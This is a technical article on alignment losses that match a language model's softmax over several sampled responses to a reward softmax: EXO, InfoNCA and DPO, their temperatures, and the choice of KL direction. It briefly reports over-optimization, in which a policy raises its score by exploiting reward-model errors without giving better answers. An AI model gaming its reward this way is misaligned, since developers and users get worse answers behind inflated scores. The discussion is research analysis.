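# Softmax probability matching over several sampled responses in language model alignment

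## The target policy and why it is matched on a few samples

Softmax probability matching is a family of methods for aligning language models, or adapting trained models to what people want from them. For each prompt, the trainer samples several responses, scores them with a reward, and turns the scores into a probability distribution over those responses. Training then adjusts the model until its own probabilities, normalized over the same responses, match that distribution. The main examples are Efficient exact optimization (EXO) and InfoNCA, both from early 2024. The full target distribution covers every response the model could write, which is too many to list.

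### Policies and rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ the probability

$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

For a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and it answers by drawing one sample from that distribution. Alignment researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL).

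Alignment usually starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This model, the reference model $\mu$, stays frozen while training updates the weights $\theta$ of a copy, $\pi_\theta$.

A reward model $r(x,y)$ gives a number to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers build one by showing people pairs of responses, asking which is better, and fitting a network to the answers. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so the absolute level of a learned reward carries no information.

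### Reward minus a penalty

Maximizing average reward alone is a poor goal because the optimal policy gives the top-scoring response every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that neither better exploration nor a better reward would fix it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would still produce only one response. In practice, the collapse makes the text repetitive and less fluent. A learned reward adds another problem, because developers fit it on responses from a particular model and its scores become unreliable on text that looks very different.

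The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)},$$

and training averages it over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of departing from $\mu$: a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets reward dominate.

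### The optimum

This objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a few lines. Put both terms under one expectation:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right is positive for every response that $\mu$ can produce, but it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum makes it a proper distribution:

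$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Now replace $\mu e^{r/\beta}$ by $Z\pi^*$ in the expression for $J$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so the target policy $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer of $J$, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the best value any policy can reach. Raising $J$ by some amount always lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ by that amount divided by $\beta$, so maximizing penalized reward is the same problem as minimizing this divergence. The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ instead measures distance from the starting point $\mu$.

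Suppose, for example, that only two responses exist, the reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ the unnormalized weights are 0.9 and $0.1 \times e^2 \approx 0.74$, so the target probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.45. The second response rises from 0.1 to 0.45 but is still less likely than the first, because the reference model gave it such a low probability. With $\beta = 0.5$ the rewards have twice the weight in the exponent, and the target probabilities become about 0.14 and 0.86.

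Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with $\mu$ as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. They value this reading because it separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. The separation is useful for judging the softmax methods, because most of them share the same target and much of the difference between them is in the approximation.

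### The normalizer, and how a softmax removes it

Computing the target probability of even one response requires $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100, and each prompt has its own $Z$. One could estimate $Z(x)$ by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over samples from $\mu$, but because of the exponential, a few rare, high-reward responses can dominate that average. A response with probability 0.001 and $e^{r/\beta} = 5000$ contributes 5 to $Z$, but eight samples will miss it more than 99% of the time.

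RL avoids computing the normalizer $Z(x)$, because leaving it out does not change the optimum. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most associated with learning from human feedback, samples from the current policy and shifts probability toward samples that did better than expected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward supplies a baseline, without which the gradient estimates can be very noisy. PPO can train a separate value model to provide a baseline instead. In its standard form, it therefore keeps a policy, a value model, a reward model and a reference model in memory, and it has many hyperparameters to tune.

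Probability matching removes $Z$ by arithmetic. Define the log-ratio of a response as $\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\mu(y|x)$. For the target policy, the formula above gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x).$$

The normalizer appears as one constant, the same for every response to the prompt. Draw $K$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from the reference model; these are the candidates. A softmax turns $K$ numbers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ into probabilities $e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$, and adding a constant to all the $a_i$ leaves those probabilities unchanged. Write $r_i$ for the reward of $y_i$ and $w^*_i$ for its ratio $\pi^*(y_i|x)/\mu(y_i|x)$. Then

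$$\frac{w^*_i}{w^*_1 + \dots + w^*_K} = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{e^{r_1/\beta} + \dots + e^{r_K/\beta}}.$$

The right-hand side needs only $K$ reward scores. It is the reward softmax. The left-hand side, with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, is the policy softmax, and it needs only the log-probabilities of $K$ known texts under two models. Training pushes the policy softmax toward the reward softmax with ordinary backpropagation, since the sampling is already over. (The actual losses let each softmax have its own temperature.)

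Dividing by $\mu$ accounts for the candidates being sampled from the reference model. Responses that $\mu$ favours already turn up more often, so the log-ratio needs to carry only the correction. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced EXO, proves that as $K$ goes to infinity, the gradient of its $K$-sample loss becomes the gradient of the full divergence between policy and target. Training runs use few candidates, often between two and eight, and the theorem alone does not establish how good the approximation is for such small samples.

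Cancelling the constant also means that the same number can be added to every candidate's log-ratio without changing the match. Take three candidates with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The reward softmax is about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Log-ratios of 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 reproduce it exactly, and so do −3, −4 and −5, although in the second case the policy has made all three responses much less likely than the reference model did. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), the InfoNCA paper, therefore gives the optimal solution only up to an arbitrary function $C(x)$ of the prompt. If the match held for every possible response, $C(x)$ would have to equal $-\log Z(x)$ because probabilities sum to one, but a match on $K$ candidates leaves it free.

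### Forward and reverse KL

"Pushing one distribution toward another" needs a measure of mismatch, and KL divergence is not symmetric. With the target written first it is the forward KL, and with the policy first it is the reverse KL:

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi^*(y|x)\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}.$$

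The derivation above produced the reverse KL. The forward and reverse KL are both zero exactly when the policy and target coincide, so minimizing either gives the same result if the policy can represent the target perfectly. If it cannot, the two generally lead to different policies.

Suppose the target policy has two peaks, one at good short answers and one at good long answers, with rambling answers of middling length between them that score badly. Suppose also that the policy being trained can have only one peak. The forward KL averages over responses drawn from the target, so it becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to one of the target's peaks. The policy that minimizes it is therefore wide enough to cover both, with a good part of its probability on the middling answers. The reverse KL averages over responses drawn from the policy itself, so it penalizes probability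 on the middling answers heavily and a missing peak fairly lightly. The policy that minimizes it is concentrated on one of the target's two peaks.

Suppose the target puts probability 0.49 on short answers, 0.02 on the valley and 0.49 on long ones. Compare a spread-out policy (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) with a concentrated one (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). The forward KL is lower for the spread-out policy (0.42 versus 1.58), but the reverse KL is lower for the concentrated one (0.64 versus 0.90). Researchers call the forward direction mean-seeking or mass-covering, and the reverse direction mode-seeking.

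Whether this picture matters for language models depends on how closely they can represent the target. One reason to expect a gap is that a reward model scores a finished response as a whole, while the policy has to commit to each token before the later ones exist. Ji and colleagues cite a 2021 proof, based on computational complexity, that models which generate token by token cannot capture every distribution of the target's form. The proof does not establish how large the gap is for a particular large model and reward. A one-dimensional drawing with a single-hill policy probably exaggerates it, since a real language model can easily produce both short and long answers.

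### DPO as the case of two candidates

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, is the best place to see the cancellation at work, because it uses the smallest possible set. The data are a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For two candidates a softmax reduces to $\sigma$ of a difference, and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\mu(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\mu(y_l|x)}\right).$$

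The DPO paper works in the opposite direction from the derivation above. It solves the target-policy formula for the reward, $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\mu) + \beta\log Z$, and substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry model. $Z$ cancels in the difference between the two rewards, leaving a maximum-likelihood fit to human choices in which the policy also serves as the reward model. Training then needs no separate reward model and no sampling. When the preference data come from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses, so that $\mu$ is at least close to the model that generated them.

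DPO replaces the reward softmax with a hard label that puts all the weight on $y_w$ and none on $y_l$. How much information this discards depends on where the label came from. If human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins some of the time, and over many similar pairs the hard labels average out to the softmax of the true rewards. A label made by comparing two reward-model scores has no such noise, so a narrow win and a large one yield the same label, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens. Chen and colleagues recover DPO with this second kind of label, by setting $K = 2$ in InfoNCA and letting the temperature of the reward softmax go to zero.

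### Where the family came from

The idea of scoring several responses and fitting the model's probabilities to them came before the theory. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used four sampled responses per prompt plus the two that came with its dataset. Its hinge loss penalizes the model whenever a lower-reward response has the higher length-normalized log-probability, and a further term trains the model to imitate the best response. It uses no reference model or KL penalty, on the grounds that all sampling happens before training. The loss therefore has no target policy in the sense used here, because the ranking term drops to zero once the order is right, however small the margins. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes RRHF as an extension of pairwise ranking to whole lists. Ji and colleagues say that most of the RL-free methods of 2023 treated alignment as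 a re-ranking problem on empirical grounds, and they credit DPO, which appeared that May, with the first theoretically sound route from the penalized objective to a simple loss. Preference ranking optimization (PRO) then extended DPO from pairs to longer rankings. EXO and InfoNCA followed in February 2024, both from Tsinghua University and with one author, Jun Zhu, in common. Each kept DPO's log-ratio but replaced the hard label with a softmax of explicit scores over $K$ responses. EXO used the reverse KL and InfoNCA the forward KL.

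## Building the loss from scored responses

Without the normalizer, the loss depends on three numbers for each candidate: its reward, its log-probability under the reference model and its log-probability under the policy. Only the policy's log-probability changes during training, so a trainer can compute the other two once and store them with the text.

### The procedure

```
# Before training, once for each prompt x
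draw K responses y[1..K] from the reference model mu
r[i]   = reward(x, y[i])
ref[i] = sum over tokens of y[i] of log mu(token | x, earlier tokens)

# At every training step, for each prompt in the batch
pol[i] = sum over tokens of y[i] of log pi_theta(token | x, earlier tokens)
log_p  = log_softmax(r / tau)             # reward softmax
log_q  = log_softmax(b * (pol - ref))     # policy softmax

forward_kl = sum(exp(log_p) * (log_p - log_q))    # InfoNCA
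reverse_kl = sum(exp(log_q) * (log_q - log_p))    # EXO

# Average one of the two over the batch and backpropagate through pol
```

The function `log_softmax` returns the logarithms of the softmax probabilities. The setting `tau` is the reward temperature, and `b` is the ratio coefficient.

InfoNCA's published code computes the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ instead of the forward KL. The two differ by $\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which does not depend on the policy, so their gradients are identical but their logged values differ. Chen and colleagues write that their loss reaches 0 at the optimum. This is true of the KL divergence, but the minimum of the cross-entropy is the entropy of the reward softmax, which is zero only when a single candidate has all the weight.

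The log-probabilities have to be sums over the response's tokens. Averaging them over the length $n$ would make the optimal log-ratio of a response proportional to $n$, so the same reward would change the log-probability of a long response much more than that of a short one. The sums also need 32-bit precision. Between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, can represent only even numbers, so a log-ratio of 0.5 between two sums near −300 would be lost. The code should compute `log_p` directly, since taking the logarithm of a very small softmax probability can give minus infinity and break the reverse KL.

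Sampling temperature is separate from the two settings in the loss. It divides a language model's logits, the raw scores that become token probabilities. Ji and colleagues divide the logits by 0.8 in all their experiments. If someone samples candidates at 0.8 but computes `ref` at 1.0, the distribution in the denominator differs from the one that produced the text. The proof that EXO's loss approaches the full divergence assumes that the two are the same.

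Both groups released code. InfoNCA's loss function takes tables of log-probabilities and rewards with one row per prompt and one column per response, so it works for any $K$. Its training scripts build on TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open-source library for this kind of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues credit a GitHub user, Wing Lian, with adding NCA, their alternative loss that evaluates each response separately, to TRL.

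A library option with one of these names may accept only pairs, which makes it a different method. On pairs with hard labels, InfoNCA is the same as DPO. EXO's version for pairs replaces the reward softmax with fixed probabilities of 0.999 for the preferred response and 0.001 for the rejected one, because the reverse KL is infinite when a label is zero. At its optimum, $b$ times the difference between the two log-ratios is $\log 999 \approx 6.9$ for every pair, however much better the preferred response was. To use the scores, the trainer must accept $K$ rewards per prompt. If it does not, adding the loss takes a few lines of code, and most of the work is loading and batching $K$ responses together.

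### Four responses, worked through

Suppose four candidates have rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $\tau = b = 1$. The exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 11.48. Dividing each by the sum gives reward softmax probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.

Training starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is 0 and the policy softmax gives each candidate 0.25. This holds whatever the texts are and however much their lengths differ. The losses at this point are

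$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{0.25} \approx 0.439, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i 0.25\log\frac{0.25}{p_i} \approx 0.554.$$

The best candidate contributes the most to the forward KL, 0.609, which the negative terms of the other three partly offset. The worst candidate contributes the most to the reverse KL, 0.513, because the policy softmax gives it a probability of 0.25, while the reward softmax gives it 0.032.

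Both losses reach zero when the log-ratios are 2, 1, 0 and −1 plus any common constant. When neighbouring log-ratios are 0.5 apart, halfway to the target spacing of 1, the policy softmax is 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. The forward KL has fallen to 0.093 and the reverse KL to 0.111.

The log-ratio is a correction to the reference model's probabilities, so a perfect match does not mean that the trained model gives these four answers in the proportions 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. If the reference model was ten times as likely to write the second response as the first, the trained model is still more likely to write the second, because the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's has risen only from 0.1 to $0.1 \times e \approx 0.27$.

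### Two temperatures and their product

The papers use the same Greek letters for different things, so it helps to set the notation side by side.

| Quantity | EXO | InfoNCA | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward temperature, $\tau$ | $\beta_r$ | $\alpha$ | 1 for human labels |
| Ratio coefficient, $b$ | $\beta_\pi$ | $\beta$ | $\beta$ |
| Total temperature | $\beta = \beta_r\beta_\pi$ | $\alpha\beta$ | $\beta$ |

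The reward temperature of 1 listed for DPO comes from Ji and colleagues and applies when human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. When labels come from comparing two scores without noise, the reward temperature is effectively zero.

The total temperature is a product because of how the two softmaxes match. They agree on every set of candidates when their exponents differ only by a constant:

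$$b\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\tau} + c(x).$$

Dividing by $b$ and exponentiating gives

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\tau b)}.$$

This is the target policy with $\beta = \tau b$. Chen and colleagues state their target as $\mu\,e^{r/\alpha}$, which is correct only when $\beta = 1$ in their notation. Their implemented loss multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta$, so its optimum is $\mu\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$. At their default settings, the two exponents differ by a factor of 100.

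Ji and colleagues derive the same product in a way that also shows what the ratio coefficient means. They define a tempered policy proportional to $\pi_\theta^{\,b}\,\mu^{1-b}$. For $b = 0.5$, this is the normalized geometric mean of the policy and the reference model, so it is about half as far from the reference as the policy is. As $K$ grows, EXO's loss approaches the reverse KL between the tempered policy and the target at temperature $\tau$. With $b = 0.5$, the tempered policy matches this target when the policy itself matches the target at temperature $\tau/2$, which is about twice as far from the reference.

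The name "exact optimization" needs qualifying when $b$ is not 1. EXO's gradient then agrees in the limit with that of penalized reward for the tempered policy, not for $\pi_\theta$, which generates the answers users see. The two objectives have the same optimum if the policy can represent any distribution, but a training run that stops early can end in different places depending on $b$.

### The same product, split differently

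Real training runs stop before reaching the optimum. With $\tau b = 0.05$, which Ji and colleagues use for most of their tasks, neighbouring log-ratios in the four-response example would have to end up 20 apart. This means the policy would have to raise the odds of each response over the next one by a factor of about 485 million.

Two settings with the same product $\tau b = 0.05$ have the same optimum, but their losses shrink at different rates during training. Once training has moved neighbouring log-ratios 5 apart, the reverse KL with $\tau = 0.05$ and $b = 1$ has fallen from 28.6 to 0.095, so almost no loss remains to drive the policy further. With $\tau = 1$ and $b = 0.05$, it has fallen from 0.554 to 0.285, so about half remains. With a small $b$, the loss therefore keeps changing the policy long after it would have nearly stopped doing so with a small $\tau$.

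That plausibly explains the pattern in EXO's ablation, which fixed the product at 0.05 and varied the split. The ablation used a dialogue task with a preference dataset from Anthropic, a 2.8-billion-parameter model and four candidates per prompt. The numbers below are win rates in percent, against the reference model's answers and against the answers people preferred in the dataset.

| $b$ | $\tau$ | GPT-4, vs reference | GPT-4, vs preferred | Reward model, vs reference | Reward model, vs preferred |
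|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 76.5 | 52.0 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 83.5 | 60.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 87.1 | 88.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 57.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 |

Smaller values of $b$ get reward model scores at least as high at every step, and $b = 1$ scores lowest. The settings $\tau = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$ did best when judged by GPT-4, which was not used in training. Ji and colleagues conclude that a small $b$ makes the policy more likely to over-optimize, that is, to raise its score by exploiting errors in the reward model without giving better answers.

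The evidence for a best setting is weak. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts per setting, each in both orders, so the standard error is about four points near 80% and five near 60%. The gap between 83.5% and 81.0% is well within that error, and even the gap between 60.0% and 52.0% is not much larger than it. The reward model's evaluations are less noisy because they use 512 prompts with four answers each, but they measure the quantity that training optimized.

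A second ablation varied $\tau$ and $b$ one at a time over 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Lowering either one raised the win rate as judged by the reward model. With $\tau$ held at 0.1, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 began to fall once $b$ dropped below 0.5. This is the clearest sign of over-optimization in the EXO paper, but the total temperature $\tau b$ also fell, from 0.05 at $b = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $b = 0.1$. The decline could therefore come mostly from the weaker overall penalty rather than from $b$ itself. In the table above, where $\tau b$ is fixed, the two smallest values of $b$ do about as well with GPT-4 as the recommended one.

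Ji and colleagues recommend a moderate $b$ and a low $\tau$, such as 0.5 and 0.1. These values are a sensible starting point for a reward model like theirs, but they do not carry over to rewards on another scale, because $\tau$ has the units of the reward.

### When soft labels turn hard

Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the reward softmax, but multiplying them by ten has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by ten. Under the reward softmax, the odds of a better candidate over a worse one are $e^{\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their rewards. The table shows these odds for the five reward temperatures that Chen and colleagues tried.

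| $\tau$ | Odds for a one-point gap | Odds for a half-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about $10^{43}$ to 1 | about $10^{21}$ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.33 | 21 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3.33 | 1.35 to 1 | 1.16 to 1 |

InfoNCA's main experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions with four responses each, written by various language models and scored by GPT-4 from 0 to 10. The default reward temperature is 0.01, so any difference between the top two scores makes the label effectively one-hot. Responses that tie for the top score share the weight equally.

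The published loss function divides the rewards by $\alpha$ and does not otherwise change them. A data pipeline could rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 beforehand, but this would make little difference. A one-point gap would become 0.1, and the odds would still be 22,000 to 1.

Suppose four responses have scores of 9, 8.5, 4 and 2. At $\tau = 1$ the labels are 0.620, 0.376, 0.004 and 0.001, which reflects that the top two are nearly equally good. At $\tau = 0.01$ the labels are 1, 0, 0 and 0 to twenty decimal places, and the loss becomes $-\log q_1$, the loss for a classifier that picks the top response out of four. The response with 8.5 then gets the same label as the one with 2, and minimizing the loss reduces the policy's share of probability on both.

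Chen and colleagues present the use of all the reward information as the main advantage of their method over DPO. At the default settings, however, the scores only determine which response ranks highest, so if InfoNCA beats DPO there, the cause has to be the larger number of competing responses. Their sweep fits this account. They tried eight values of $b$ from 0.0003 to 1 along with the five values of $\tau$, and found performance more sensitive to $b$. Moving $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.1 hardly changes the labels when scores are at least half a point apart, so it should have little effect.

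The default ratio coefficient is also 0.01, which makes the total temperature 0.0001. At the optimum, log-ratios would differ by 10,000 for every point of difference in score. The trained policy stays far from that optimum, with a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.47 after one pass through the data. With these settings, the formula for the optimum is of very little use for predicting the resulting model, and $b$, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the model moves.

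A small $b$ is still useful because it helps keep the policy softmax from saturating. Log-ratios are sums over hundreds of tokens, so they can easily differ by 10 or 20 between responses after modest training. A difference of 10 saturates the softmax at $b = 1$ but changes the odds by only about 10% at $b = 0.01$.

EXO's labels are fairly hard as well. For a reward model trained under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 1 means that people prefer the better response 73% of the time. At $\tau = 1$, the reward softmax over two candidates equals the predicted split of human choices. At $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in EXO's experiments, the 73% preference becomes a label of 0.99995, and a 55% preference (a gap of 0.2) becomes 0.88. The largest entry of the reward softmax, averaged over the dataset, measures how hard the labels are in practice. If this average is close to 1, the labels carry little information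 beyond which response scored highest.

### Leaving the reference out of the log-ratio

Someone short of memory might want to drop `ref` from the code and use $b\log\pi_\theta$ alone. The loss still runs and the gradients are well-behaved, but the optimum is different. Matching now requires $b\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = r(x,y)/\tau + c(x)$, so

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/(\tau b)}.$$

The target no longer depends on the reference model. In the previous section's two-response example, with reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, rewards 0 and 2, and $\beta = 1$, removing the reference changes the target from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.12 and 0.88.

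That may be acceptable with only two possible responses, but it is a serious problem with all possible texts, because every string now starts with equal weight and nearly all strings are nonsense. Even if $10^{100}$ of the roughly $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens make sense, at a total temperature of 1 sensible text would need a reward about 850 units higher than nonsense just to give the two groups equal total probability. Reward models have seen very little nonsense in training, and nothing guarantees such a gap.

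The missing reference also affects the first training step, because the log-probability of a whole text depends heavily on its length. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, responses of 100 and 300 tokens have total log-probabilities of −100 and −300. Even at $b = 0.01$, the policy softmax starts out favouring the shorter one by $e^2$, or about 7 to 1, regardless of quality. If the longer response has the better score, the loss pushes its log-probability up, and the other's down, by a large amount. Subtracting the reference log-probabilities removes this effect, since every log-ratio starts at zero. RRHF reduces it by dividing each log-probability by the response's length.

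Chen and colleagues tested the change by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The scores are from MT-bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to a set of conversation tasks. The last column is the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Model | MT-bench | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 6.45 | 0 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 0.47 |
| InfoNCA without the reference | 4.65 | 4.39 |
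| InfoNCA without the reference, plus a supervised fine-tuning term | 7.15 | 0.26 |

Without the reference, InfoNCA produced a model that did worse than the one it started from and drifted about nine times as far as with ordinary InfoNCA. Dropping the reference from NCA also hurt, but less (5.82 without it, 7.52 with it). Adding a supervised fine-tuning term as a regularizer reversed most of the harm for InfoNCA, so training without a reference model needs some other way to limit drift. Dropping the reference also saves little memory when the candidates are fixed, because its log-probabilities can be stored in advance and the reference model need not be in memory during training.

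### The case for a target without the reference

Some researchers object on principle to including the reference model in the target. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) passes the reference model's biases on to the aligned model. When people legitimately differ, for example with 51% preferring one answer and 49% the other, they want the model to give the two answers in about those proportions. They call a policy preference matching when each response's probability is proportional to its exponentiated reward, $\pi(y|x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$, without a reference model term. This policy is the optimum of the reference-free softmax loss when $\tau b = 1$.

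The bias is easy to see with two responses. At $\beta = 1$, the standard target gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times the fraction of people who prefer it. Suppose 70% of people prefer the second response, but the reference model gives the first a probability of 90%. The products are $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$ and $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$, so the aligned model gives the first response 79% of the time. A perfect reward model does not help, because the error is in the target. Switching to another penalty from the same broad family of divergences does not help either. If the reference model gives a response essentially no probability, the aligned model almost never produces it, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

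They then derive which penalty would produce a matching policy. For one prompt with possible responses $1, \dots, k$, the problem is to maximize $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$ subject to the probabilities summing to one, where $R$ is an unknown regularizer. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi_i$ to zero gives

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) + \lambda = 0,$$

with $\lambda$ the multiplier for the constraint. At a matching policy, $r_i = \log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating once more leaves

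$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0.$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, so integrating twice gives $R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$. Averaged over the policy, the $C_1$ and $C_2$ terms are constant, which leaves an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1. The KL penalty has an extra term, $\beta\log\mu$, that does not appear in this solution.

The nonsense problem appeared in their experiments. They trained two models with PPO on the entropy bonus alone and measured perplexity, roughly the inverse of the average probability per token, which is low for predictable text. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, produced unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty. The damage was milder for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15, against 5.48 with the KL penalty.

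The remedy is to apply the pure entropy penalty to responses with high enough probability under the reference model, and the usual KL penalty to the rest. Among the likely responses, the optimal policy then still matches the preference model, and the reference model is used only to determine what counts as normal text. The mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of responses, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

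These gains came with a large change in style. At the setting that gave 1.57, the average length of Llama-2-7B's responses rose from 108 to 254, and perplexity from 4.82 to 5.64. The method targets the same quantity used to measure its success, so the gains do not establish that people would find the answers more representative. At InfoNCA's default settings, the total temperature would have been 0.0001, which concentrates the target on the highest-scoring text and removes minority answers, so its poor result without the reference does not test preference matching.

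A deeper problem is that the formula assigns probability to exact strings, while people have preferences about answers. Suppose half of people prefer tea and half coffee, so every response recommending either has the same reward. If there are ten times as many ways to recommend tea, a policy that matches preferences string by string recommends tea ten times as often. Keeping the reference model in the formula has a similar weakness, because its probabilities then set the balance between tea and coffee, but at least they come from text that people wrote. Matching the split of opinion would require a reward or penalty defined on groups of responses with the same meaning, which neither version of the softmax loss has.

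## Choosing the direction of the KL divergence

The forward and reverse losses compare the same two softmaxes and differ only in which one supplies the weights. With $p_i$ for the reward softmax and $q_i$ for the policy softmax of candidate $i$, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = \sum_{i=1}^K p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_{i=1}^K q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

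InfoNCA minimizes the forward loss, and EXO minimizes the reverse loss. Ji and colleagues also derive the forward loss by generalizing DPO, replacing its sigmoid with a softmax over $K$ responses and its hard label with the reward softmax. This is the InfoNCA loss in different notation, so their results for "DPO with a reward model" are tests of InfoNCA at their settings. They argue that DPO and this generalization minimize the wrong divergence, and that this makes the trained model worse.

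Ji and colleagues start from the equivalence of penalized reward and reverse KL derived earlier. These two measures always rank a pair of imperfect policies in the same order, while forward KL may reverse it. In the earlier example with short, medium-length and long answers, the concentrated policy therefore has the higher penalized reward, although it almost never gives the good long answers. Ji and colleagues accept this. They argue that forward KL gives up quality for diversity, which makes sense only if the extra responses are good, and the spread-out policy gives a bad medium-length answer 40% of the time. A developer who values variety can reply that penalized reward is only a stand-in for what people want.

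### Conflicting names

The same loss goes by opposite names in different papers. In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write both directions as one family, $\sum_i p_i f(q_i/p_i)$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The forward loss uses $f(u) = -\log u$ and the reverse loss uses $f(u) = u\log u$. Because they write the policy first in every divergence, they say that DPO minimizes the "reverse KL" and EXO the "forward KL", and they note in a footnote that other papers use the opposite order.

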